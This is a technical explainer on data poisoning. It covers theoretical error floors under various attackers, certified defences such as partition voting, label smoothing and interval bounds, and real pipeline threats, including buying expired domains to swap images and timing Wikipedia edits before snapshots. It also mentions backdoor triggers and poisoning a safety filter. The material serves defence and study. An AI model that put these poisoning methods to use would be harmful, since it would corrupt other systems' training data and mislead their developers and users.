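An attacker with access to the bank's stored records can do more, because it can look at them before deciding which to change. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) models this attacker, which sees the whole sample and replaces records of its choice with arbitrary ones. The number it may replace is random, with an average of $\eta m$. This is an in-place attack with no limit on how much it can change each record.

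Bshouty and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an error below $2\eta$ for any non-trivial class. A learner can reach any target error above $2\eta$ with a moderate number of records if the class has a finite VC dimension, although the computation may take impractically long.

In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) explains where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the contested profile now makes up 20% of applicants, or 200 of 1,000 records. The attacker changes the labels on 100 of them, so the bank again sees 100 approvals and 100 refusals. Because each change removes a true record and adds a false one, an attacker with a 10% budget can balance the evidence about 20% of applicants.

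Because this attack changes only labels, an attacker who can flip a share $\eta$ of the labels but can't touch the features imposes the same floor of $2\eta$. In the worst case, an in-place attacker gains nothing by also controlling the features. This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' finding that crafted emails were much more damaging than emails with flipped labels, because they used a particular dataset and learner, while the theorem's floor is for the distribution most favourable to label flipping.

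Random label errors don't impose such a floor, because most labels for the contested profile would still be correct. For some classes, efficient learners can reach any desired accuracy at any random flip rate below one half.

This theory has no separate model for an attacker who modifies features. Such an attacker is a restricted version of the nasty attacker, so any upper bound on error that a learner can guarantee against nasty noise still holds. The lower bound of $2\eta$ need not apply, because a small limit on each change may prevent the attacker from making two rules look alike. The theory's guarantees also depend on how many records are altered, regardless of how much each one changes, so they don't cover an attacker who adds faint noise to every image, even though adversarial training can limit the damage.

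### Random predictions lower the floor

All these floors apply only to classifiers that give one fixed answer for each input. If the bank tosses a coin for every applicant with the contested profile, it is wrong about half of them whichever rule is true. At 10% malicious noise, this lowers its expected error from 11.1% to 5.6%.

Blanc proves that learners that randomize their predictions can get arbitrarily close to this halved error for any class with finite VC dimension $d$. Getting within $\epsilon$ of it takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ training records. The improvement against the other attackers varies. The table gives the best error a learner can guarantee when the noise rate is 10%.

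| Attacker | Fixed predictions | Random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 20% | 10% |
| Label changes only | 20% | 10% |

With random predictions, control over features does help the attacker, but only if the learner doesn't know how common each kind of applicant is. A label flipper leaves the features unchanged, so the training set still reflects the true mix of applicants, whereas a nasty attacker can distort that mix. The bank could remove this advantage with past applications whose features it trusts, even without the decisions. Blanc shows that such an unlabelled sample can substitute for knowing the distribution, though it may have to be larger than the labelled training set.

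The floors for fixed predictions also depend on "heavy" inputs, which appear repeatedly in the data. If no input is heavy, the learner can toss the coin once for each possible input and keep the results, which gives a fixed classifier with about the same error as the random one. Applications with a handful of yes-or-no features may well include heavy inputs, because many applications can be identical. Photographs are rarely identical, so the lower floors are the relevant ones for image classifiers.

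### Is choosing the records a real advantage?

A learner with unlimited time can hold the error to a small multiple of $\eta$ under either malicious or nasty noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two for learners that must run in a reasonable time. They find that the answer depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs or just one.

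For learners that must handle every distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder. If an efficient learner achieves error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise, the researchers can convert it into an efficient learner with error of about

$$\varepsilon(1-\eta) + \eta$$

under nasty noise at the same rate. At a rate of 10%, an error of 11.1% becomes 20%, and an error of 5.6% becomes 15%, the same values as in the table.

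This is because a nasty attacker removes some records and adds others. A learner that withstands malicious noise can already handle the additions. The removals only make some kinds of record rarer, as if the data came from a different distribution, and this learner works for every distribution.

That argument fails for a learner designed for a single distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large in that setting. For example, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn accurately at some malicious noise rate, but that no efficient learner can predict with even 51% accuracy at a nasty noise rate 1,000 times lower. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

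The class is built around a secret key. On one part of the inputs, the labels contain many copies of an encoded key. On the rest, the labels look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. A malicious attacker can contradict a bit of the code by adding records with the opposite label, but the conflicting labels reveal the tampering, and the learner can recover the key from the other bits. A nasty attacker can overwrite a bit without leaving a trace. Because the codes are mostly zeros, it can change the few ones to zeros, which makes every key look the same.

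Blanc and colleagues call this class artificial, and nobody would meet it in practice. They also find that the gap is small for a common kind of algorithm, which gives the same result if someone adds two copies of a record with opposite labels, because the copies cancel out. Against such an algorithm, an attacker who can only add records needs two of them to imitate one in-place flip, one to cancel the genuine record and one to supply the false label. The researchers can convert an algorithm of this kind that tolerates 10% malicious noise into one that tolerates nearly 5% nasty noise for the same distribution.

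### Clean labels and chosen mistakes

An attacker limited to correctly labelled records can barely raise the overall error. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, assume that some rule in the class labels every record correctly and let the attacker add any number of records with those labels. A learner that fits all the data still fits the $m$ genuine records, so its error stays at roughly $d/m$.

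This is close to adversarial sampling from an unlimited pool, yet real records lowered the fair classifier's accuracy on COMPAS by 20 points. Most of the hard examples in that pool were genuine but contradicted the rule that fitted the clean set, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption of clean labels. The fairness constraint also gave some of them extra influence.

Even when the total error stays low, the attacker may be able to choose which inputs the learner misclassifies. Blum and colleagues measure this with the attackable rate, the share of test inputs that the attacker could make the learner misclassify by adding correctly labeled records chosen for each input.

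Two accurate learners can have very different attackable rates. Suppose the bank approves applicants whose risk score falls within some interval, and the true rule refuses everyone. One learner approves the longest interval that contains no refusal in the training data. To get a particular applicant approved, the attacker adds genuine refusals everywhere except near that applicant's score, until the gap around it is the longest. This works for any score not already in the data, so the learner's attackable rate is 100%. A second learner approves the shortest interval that contains all the approvals it has seen, or nobody if it has seen none. Its attackable rate is about $1/m$.

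The second learner is safe because it approves only applicants whom every rule consistent with the data would approve. Adding correct records can enlarge the approved region, but never beyond the true one. The method also works for any class where the overlap of two rules is also a rule, such as approving applicants whose income and debt each fall within a range, for which $d$ is 4. By Blum and colleagues' formula, about 15,000 applications are enough to keep the attackable rate below 1% with 95% confidence, however many correct records the attacker adds.

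For weighted scores with two or more features, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if applicants may fall arbitrarily close to the boundary. A gap between the classes makes a guarantee possible, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Support vector machines have this exponential requirement even when the gap is wide and the attacker can add only one record.

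Limiting the attacker to $t$ added records makes the problem manageable for every class with a finite VC dimension $d$. The learner needs on the order of $dt/\varepsilon$ training records, and some classes require that many. The attacker's share of the training records must therefore stay below roughly $\varepsilon/d$. With $d = 11$ and a target of $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is about 0.09%, ignoring constants. Under malicious noise, the corresponding limit for an overall error of 1% is 0.99%, regardless of $d$.

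### A separate attack for every input

Gao and colleagues also let the attacker tailor the training data to one test input, but they allow false labels and let the attacker replace, flip, add or remove up to $b$ records. They check whether the learner errs on each test input after training on the worst set the attacker could produce for it, then average the result over all inputs, so every applicant faces a separate attack with the full budget.

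They prove that any PAC-learnable class stays learnable if the budget's share of the training set shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, as when $b = \sqrt{m}$. They state the theorems for replacement and note that they extend to attackers who both remove and add records. The guarantee therefore also covers flipping, which is a kind of replacement, and attackers who only add or only remove records.

One of the proofs needs only a random subsample. The learner trains on $k = \sqrt{m/b}$ records and ignores the rest. With a million records and a budget of 100, it uses 100 records, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most

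$$\frac{kb}{m} = \frac{100 \times 100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

This fails if the attacker can predict the random choice. For that case, Gao and colleagues divide the data into separate blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote. This method also yields a certificate for each prediction.

When the attacker's budget is a fixed fraction of the training set, linear classifiers can have an expected error approaching 100%. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $p$ dimensions, the learner can tolerate even less, and the budget must be vanishingly small compared with $m/\sqrt{p}$. An indiscriminate nasty attacker must use one poisoned training set for all test inputs, so a learner can hold the error to about $2\eta$ when the attacker corrupts a small share $\eta$ of the data.

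Blum and colleagues cite earlier results that seem to conflict with the positive theorem but can hold alongside it. In these results, an attacker can make a learner fail on a particular input almost every time by replacing about $\sqrt{m}$ records with other correctly labelled ones. The attacks start from an input on which the learner already fails for a noticeable share of random training sets, and a learner with enough data has few such inputs.

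### Worst cases and actual models

The floors apply to the worst distribution for a given class, and the achievable error on a real dataset may be much lower. If an attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean set, the malicious-noise floor is 30% error. But with that much poison on MNIST-1-7, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an approximate limit of 7% test error for a defender who knew the true class centroids. For the 30% floor to apply there, two plausible rules would have to disagree about a large share of the digits, and the defender's filter would have to let the conflicting records through.

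Actual learners can also do much worse than the floor. Adding 3% poison to the Enron emails raised a support vector machine's error from 3% to almost 24%, whereas the floor for that budget is 3%. The theory's best learner picks the rule that misclassifies the fewest records, so each poisoned record counts once, but a support vector machine uses the hinge loss, under which one extreme record can outweigh many ordinary ones. The theorems also assume that some rule in the class labels every email correctly, and the 3% error without poison suggests that none did.

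For neural networks, the guarantees usually require far more data than anyone has. The dog-and-fish classifier that Shafahi and colleagues attacked had 2,048 adjustable weights in its last layer, so $d$ is about 2,000. At a precision of 10% ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), a requirement on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ is about 200,000 images, but the training set had only 1,801. The theorems therefore can't establish whether the classifier is safe or will fail. Gao and colleagues tested several kinds of model against targeted poisoning and found that more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to limit overfitting, did not help.

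These limits do not cover backdoors. The theorems measure error on inputs from the clean distribution, where the attacker's trigger almost never appears, so a model could meet any of the error guarantees above and still respond to the trigger every time.

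## Which guarantees hold against which attacker?

The limits in learning theory assume the data most favourable to the attacker, whereas a certificate applies to the data the bank holds. It guarantees that no attack within the budget could have changed a particular prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for a given budget.

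Some methods count corrupted records, others count labels or features. A large certificate against one attacker can be worthless against another.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

The defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation* divides the training records into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents, so adding or removing one record changes one part and at most one vote.

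Suppose the bank trains 100 models on 100 parts. For one applicant, 70 models vote to refuse and 30 to approve. An attacker who corrupts one part may switch its vote from refusal to approval, which narrows the gap of 40 votes by two. After 20 corrupted parts, the vote is 50 to 50. If the bank resolves ties in favour of refusal, 20 corrupted parts cannot change the decision, but 21 might. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the certificate is

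$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival class $c'$ and 0 otherwise. If ties went to approval, the bank's certificate would be 19.

The bank can compute $\rho$ from the data it has, even if they are already poisoned. If the attacker made at most $\rho$ changes, training on the clean set would have led to the same decision. In contrast, the approximate certificates by Steinhardt and colleagues require clean data.

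The proof assumes that training on the same part of the data always produces the same model. The program therefore sorts the records in each part before training and fixes the random seed, so an attacker gains nothing by reordering the data.

### Converting insertions, flips and replacements

The budget $\rho$ counts every record the attacker adds or removes. Replacing a record uses two units, because the old record may leave one part and the new one may enter another. Gao and colleagues define an attacker who may remove $b$ records and add $b$, so a certificate of 20 covers $b = 10$.

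A label flip can affect two votes if the hash uses the label, because the record may move to another part, but only one if the hash uses features alone. In the experiments on images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, which a feature change can alter but a label flip cannot.

| Attack on a 70-to-30 vote, ties to the leader | Largest number that cannot change the result |
|---|---|
| Records added | 20 |
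| Records removed | 20 |
| Labels flipped in place, hash uses features only | 20 |
| Labels flipped in place, hash uses the label too | 10 |
| Features changed in place | 10 |
| Records replaced | 10 |

The attackers modeled by Chang and colleagues and by Van and colleagues all add records, so the same limit of 20 applies to sampling, flipping and feature modification. The certificate does not distinguish genuine applications from invented ones, so it is valid against a sampling attacker but does not account for how little that attacker can do.

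Repeated records are an exception because they have the same hash. A sampling attacker who adds one application 50 times therefore corrupts only one part. An attacker who can craft points could change each of the 50 copies slightly to spread them over many parts.

### What a large certificate costs

With $k$ models, no certificate can exceed $k/2$, even when the vote is unanimous. Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates but leaves each model with less data. The table gives results for the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The median certificate is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

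| Data | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

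Voting worked well on MNIST even though each of the 3,000 models saw only about 20 images. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small samples, so splitting the training set into 250 parts instead of 50 lowered the median certificate. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right less than half the time, so no median certificate was possible.

The best CIFAR-10 certificate covers nine inserted images or four edited ones. Geiping and colleagues edited 500 images in their main attack on the same dataset, so the certificate does not rule out that their attack would defeat the vote. The vote may still withstand it, because a model can tolerate far more edits than its certificate guarantees.

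Because of the $k/2$ limit, no such certificate can cover budgets as large as those in the fairness experiments either. If the attacker's insertions make up a share $s$ of the training set, the defender must split the set into parts that average at most $1/(2s)$ records, which is 50 records for a share of 1%. Chang and colleagues added 211 records to 2,111, a share of 9.1%, so each model could learn from only five or six records.

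A better defence may not avoid this problem. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a correct prediction requires at least $n$ clean records, a training set of $N$ records can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If so, splitting the training set into about $N/n$ parts and having a model trained on each part vote would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible. The conjecture has not been proven in general.

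### When only labels can change

A defender who trusts the features can obtain much larger certificates. A second method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* first learns features from all the training images without their labels, then trains each model on the labels in its own part of the data. Because the models share the learned features, having few labels in a part hurts its model less.

With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and the median certificate was 392 flips, compared with nine insertions under the general method. On MNIST, 3,000 parts gave 93.9% accuracy and a median of 645 flips, about 1.1% of the labels. On traffic signs, 400 parts gave 95.8% accuracy and a median of 176 flips. These certificates fail if the attacker can alter even one image, because that image could affect the features used by every model.

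The certified budget was far larger for distinguishing ones from sevens. A specialised version of the method was 95.5% accurate and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. This probably worked because the images form two natural groups, so the labels are needed only to determine which group is which.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) presents a different defence against the same attacker. It predicts whatever most models would predict if each were trained on a copy of the data in which every label had been flipped at random with probability $q$. If an attacker flips a few labels, the random flips largely hide the difference, so a prediction backed by a strong majority should stay the same.

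For two classes, if a share $p$ of the models vote for the winner, the prediction cannot change under $r$ adversarial flips as long as

$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Suppose 99.9% of the models vote to refuse an applicant. The certificate covers one flip at $q = 0.1$ and 34 at $q = 0.4$. But more noise usually weakens the majority. If the majority falls to 90% at $q = 0.4$, the certificate covers only six flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a calculation that takes more compute but certifies about twice as many flips for the same majority.

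Using linear least squares on fixed features avoids the need to train the noisy models. A prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, with weights that depend only on the features. This makes it possible to bound $p$ mathematically, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than just with high probability.

On the dog-and-fish data, their attack on an undefended network could change more than 99% of the test predictions, each with at most 23 label flips. With a noise level of $q = 0.0001$, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 81.3% accuracy against 23 flips. By the formula, certifying that many flips at this noise level requires the minority vote's probability to be below about $10^{-184}$, so they needed high-precision arithmetic.

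On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified half the test images against 175 label flips, while voting certified half against more than twice as many. Both methods used features from the same unsupervised learning technique, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The gap was larger on MNIST (under 200 flips for smoothing and 645 for voting), but smoothing had weaker features there.

### Why label noise does not protect features

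The smoothing proof compares training sets that differ only in their labels. If an attacker alters a training image, the weights $\alpha_i$ change too, and adding noise to the labels does not account for that.

Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their certificate also covers clean-label attacks. They argue that changing an image until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label, but the resulting training sets are different. In the earlier four-bit example, the feature modifier could submit $(1000, 0)$, which the label flipper could not produce. The proof therefore doesn't cover feature changes, and they leave random noise on the inputs to future work.

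Adding noise to the features can also provide a certificate, though early ones were small. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports that the largest certificate from one such method, by Weber and colleagues, was equivalent to changing two pixels in total across all 13,007 images of ones and sevens. The budget covers the combined change to the entire training set, so even slight changes to thousands of images soon exceed it.

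### Dividing the features among models

Suppose an attacker inside a credit agency can change the existing-debt figure the agency supplies for every applicant. Every training record may then be corrupt, so a certificate that holds only for a limited number of corrupt records is useless. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features among the models in an ensemble. Each model trains on all the records but uses only its own features, so false debt figures can affect only one vote.

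The voting formula stays the same, but the budget is now the number of features the attacker can change. A feature counts once even if the attacker changes it in every training record and in the new application. The certificate therefore also covers backdoor triggers that use only a few features.

The table shows the settings with the largest median certificates. A feature in the image datasets is one pixel, including all its colours. For the two regression tasks, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true house price.

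| Data | Features | Models | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 62.4% | 13 features |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 87.2% | 12 features |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 76.1% | 4 features |
| House prices | 352 | 21 | 65.5% | 3 features |

Each CIFAR-10 model received only about nine pixels, spread evenly over the image. The classification results also use a run-off, in which every model votes between the top two classes from the first round, so models that first voted for another class can still affect the result. With a single round of voting, the best median certificates were 11 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 9 for MNIST.

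This method's guarantee works best when an attacker controls a few fixed columns of the data. It does not cover every attacker who changes features. Faint noise across a whole photograph affects every model, even if the attacker alters only a few photographs. Van and colleagues' attacker changes just one feature per record, but may choose a different feature each time and so affect every model.

When only the features are divided among the models, every model still trains on all the labels, so one label flip could change every vote in the worst case. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that dividing the records as well solves this, with a certificate that counts altered features and flipped labels together. The rule that assigns records must not depend on anything the attacker can change. If it used pixel sums, for example, altering one pixel in every image could move records between all the models.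 A record's fixed position in the file would be safer. Dividing both ways also leaves each model with few features and few records, which is likely to lower accuracy.

### Bounding every possible training run

Voting and smoothing require the developer to change how the model learns or predicts. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead analyse an ordinary model in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. At each training step, their program computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could make it take.

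Every interval starts with zero width because the attacker cannot affect the initial parameters. For each batch, the program bounds the gradient of every record over all parameters in the current intervals. It then finds how far the attacker could push each parameter by altering up to $n$ records, and widens the intervals accordingly. After training, it certifies a prediction if no parameters within the final intervals would change it.

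The attacker may change features, labels or both within set limits. If attackers can add or remove arbitrary records, the developer must change training to clip large gradients, because otherwise a single extreme record could move the parameters without limit.

The intervals can become much wider than the true range. Suppose the bank estimates average late payments from ten records with a mean of 5, and the attacker can shift one record by up to 1. The mean of the altered data then lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Training starts at an estimate of 0 and moves it halfway towards the mean at each step. After one step, the estimate lies between 2.45 and 2.55. After two, it lies between 3.675 and 3.825, but the interval calculation gives 3.625 to 3.875. The 3.625 comes from combining the lowest estimate with a gradient calculated at the highest, although no real training run has both. After ten steps,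 the true range is about 0.2 wide and the calculated interval is 11.3 wide.

For this reason, useful results often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. A larger batch dilutes the effect of $n$ altered records, and fewer passes give the intervals less time to grow. The budget limits altered records per batch rather than across the training set, so a certificate for $n$ per batch also holds for $n$ in total.

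The type of attack also affects the bounds. On a synthetic two-class dataset, five label flips per batch produced bounds about as wide as those for 200 small feature changes. A flip changes a binary label completely, while the feature changes were limited in size. These are bounds on possible damage, so they do not show that flips were actually that much more harmful.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the interval method with other methods on MNIST, using label flips and 32 fixed features. It outperformed label smoothing only for small numbers of flips and never outperformed voting. But voting required 3,000 models, while the interval method trains one and typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

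They also tested it on eye scans, starting with a network that had never seen one type of abnormality and retraining only its last layers. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new abnormality. With label flips alone, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's up to about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the new scans. With feature changes of 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that level at about 500 altered scans. The noise in unlearnable images is slightly larger, at 8/255 or about 0.03, and usually covers the entire training set.

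The largest model tested was PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from road images. The program again covered only retraining of the last layers, and the attacker could slightly alter the recorded angles. The bounds on prediction error widened as the number of altered angles grew.

### Exact answers for small models

The 2026 method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids the growth of intervals by treating the whole training run as one mixed-integer problem. It could handle five label flips in classification and far more altered labels in regression. For a linear model trained on 320 diabetes records, it found the best attack that altered 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The attack was designed to keep the training loss high, and it made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

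Another test let the attacker arbitrarily replace eight of 80 iris flower measurements. On these small classification datasets, the older methods could not certify any accuracy, because each record had a large effect on training. When the solver runs out of time, its bound is at least as tight as the interval method's.

The exact and interval methods both assume a fixed starting point and a fixed order of records, so each certificate applies to only one training run. A developer who retrains with a different random seed must calculate it again. Neither certificate covers an attacker who can reorder the data, but the voting method does because it sorts the records first.

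Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) developed exact certificates for label poisoning of graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. They replace the network with its neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the trained network as linear in its parameters. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the certificates may not be exact for a network of ordinary size.

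Gosch and colleagues (2026) study certificates for graph networks when the attacker can poison labels or the links between items. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) brings together poisoning certificates, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model).

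The next table compares the main methods by what they count and the scale at which researchers tested them. "Largest setting" means the largest training set for the voting, smoothing and exact methods, and the largest network for interval bounds.

| Method | Attacker covered | Budget unit | Largest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over records | Adds, removes or changes any records | Records added plus records removed | 60,000 digits, 3,000 networks |
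| Voting with trusted features | Flips labels only | Labels | 60,000 digits, 3,000 classifiers |
| Smoothing over labels | Flips labels only | Labels | 60,000 digits, linear model on 30 fixed features |
| Voting over features | Changes a few features in any number of records | Features | More than 3 million weather records, 21 models |
| Interval bounds | Changes features or labels within limits; adds or removes records if training clips gradients | Records per batch | Last layers of a steering network |
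| Exact mixed-integer program | Changes features or labels within limits, or replaces records | Records in the training set | 320 records, linear model |

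## Which attacker fits which training pipeline?

A certificate protects the bank only if it covers what people with access to the data can do. In the loan example from Chang and colleagues, one insider selects which applications enter the records and the other influences the loan decisions, but neither can invent applicants. Applicants can overstate their income on the form but don't make the decision.

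The bank would need a different check for each kind of attack. It could find missing files by comparing the training set with a log of every application received. To find false decisions, a second officer could review a random sample of applications, and to find false incomes, the bank could compare the recorded incomes with payslips. Each check would probably miss the other two kinds of attack.

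The same reasoning applies to other pipelines. The table assumes that people have only the access that normally comes with their role.

| Who has access | Adds records | Changes labels | Changes features | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who selects files | Real ones only | No | No | Full log of applications |
| Paid annotator | Only if asked to write examples | Yes | No | Several annotators per item |
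| Product reviewer | Yes | Own ratings only | Own text only | Purchase records |
| Owner of a listed web address | No | No | Yes, without limit | Fingerprint of the original file |
| Wikipedia editor | Yes | No separate labels | Yes, until someone reverts the edit | Delay before releasing a snapshot |
| Supplier of a dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Independent review of sampled records |

### Annotators and reviewers

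Paid annotators receive items that someone else has chosen and return labels, so they can flip labels but not edit features. They can corrupt only the items assigned to them, whereas the attacks by Xiao and colleagues can target any label in the training set. The same limit applies to an annotator who flips preferences between a language model's answers. Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and answers, and Vassilev and colleagues note that developers collect this data from large numbers of people too. Anyone who writes those answers can craft whole records, and a certificate against label flips does not protect against that.

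Having several people label each item makes flipping harder. Suppose 10% of annotators are dishonest and agree on which labels to flip. If one person labels each item, they can corrupt 10% of the labels. If three randomly chosen people label each item and the majority decides, at least two of the three must be dishonest. Assuming that honest annotators make no mistakes, this happens for

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

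of the items, at three times the cost. Majority voting doesn't help when most annotators share a bias. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of annotators who systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour.

After an attack, records of who supplied each label let a developer who discovers a dishonest annotator find everything that person labelled. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the change cryptographically. It also recommends keeping an append-only ledger of changes, which nobody can rewrite without detection. These signatures don't show whether the labels are correct.

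A customer who reviews a product writes the text (the features) and chooses the star rating (the label), so the customer can add crafted points but can't alter other people's reviews. Requiring a purchase makes each fake review more expensive, and limiting reviews per account forces an attacker to open many accounts. Whether a fake review counts as poison depends on the task. An invented five-star review that praises a product is a correctly labelled example for a sentiment classifier, but false evidence for a recommender system.

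Some contributors control only the features. Vassilev and colleagues describe services where anyone can submit suspicious files, and antivirus programs or other outside methods provide the labels. An attacker can add altered files but has to accept whatever labels they receive, which is the usual setting for a clean-label attack.

### Images that change after the list is made

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the domains in these datasets had expired. Anyone could buy such a domain and serve new images from the old addresses. They called this attack split-view poisoning,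 because the maintainer and the developer see different content.

The buyer can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, so this is in-place feature modification, but without a limit $r$ on the size of the change. A buyer who puts a picture of a dog under a caption about a fish creates the same kind of false record as someone who relabels a picture of a dog as a fish. The buyer can also return an error instead of an image, which removes the record.

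At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images, by buying expired domains for about $60 a year. With $1,000, an attacker could control more, but less than 1% of any dataset in the study. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so it already included expired domains for sale on the day of its release.

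These shares are large enough for a targeted attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images with text. They replaced only images with suitable captions on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. In 60% of trials, the model assigned a chosen image to the class the attacker wanted. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

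Certified voting would be impractical against an attacker who can replace 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. If the developer assigned records to parts by web address, which the attacker can't change, each replaced image would affect only one part and the model trained on it. Even so, guaranteeing a prediction against 40,000 replacements would require more than 80,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 images.

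To find out whether developers still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They returned errors instead of images and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. To check whether anyone had already used the attack, they searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed. Among the larger domains in the CC3M dataset, they found one match, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M.

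### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers to download periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit stays in the snapshot if the copying program reaches the page before they remove it. Carlini and colleagues called timing an edit this way frontrunning.

The timing was predictable. The program copied English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in order of their identification numbers at a fairly steady speed. Wikipedia also published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach article $i$ from its progress through the previous snapshot:

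$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot, and the other two times are from the previous one. Most predictions were accurate to about 30 minutes. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to revert it. About a third of reversions took more than an hour, though.

From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and they acknowledged that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that share. However, they counted only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise the share. Most of the other languages they studied were more exposed than English, because smaller snapshots finish sooner and their timing is easier to predict.

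The distinction between features and labels is less useful when a language model is trained to predict each next word in a text. The text provides both the input and the correct answer, so an attacker who edits a sentence changes both.

### What maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues asked maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. By the 2024 revision of their paper, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, had done so. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

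Hashes only help if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them. Strict checking also discards many harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash even if the picture looks the same. Fingerprints that ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's fingerprint.

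For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that a one-day hold would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the 2024 revision of the paper does not report a change. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described the snapshots as taken at known times and recommended the same two remedies.

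Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original and no moderators. The guidance suggests using an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them. It advises organisations that can't vet crawled data not to use such data for now.

### Datasets from a supplier

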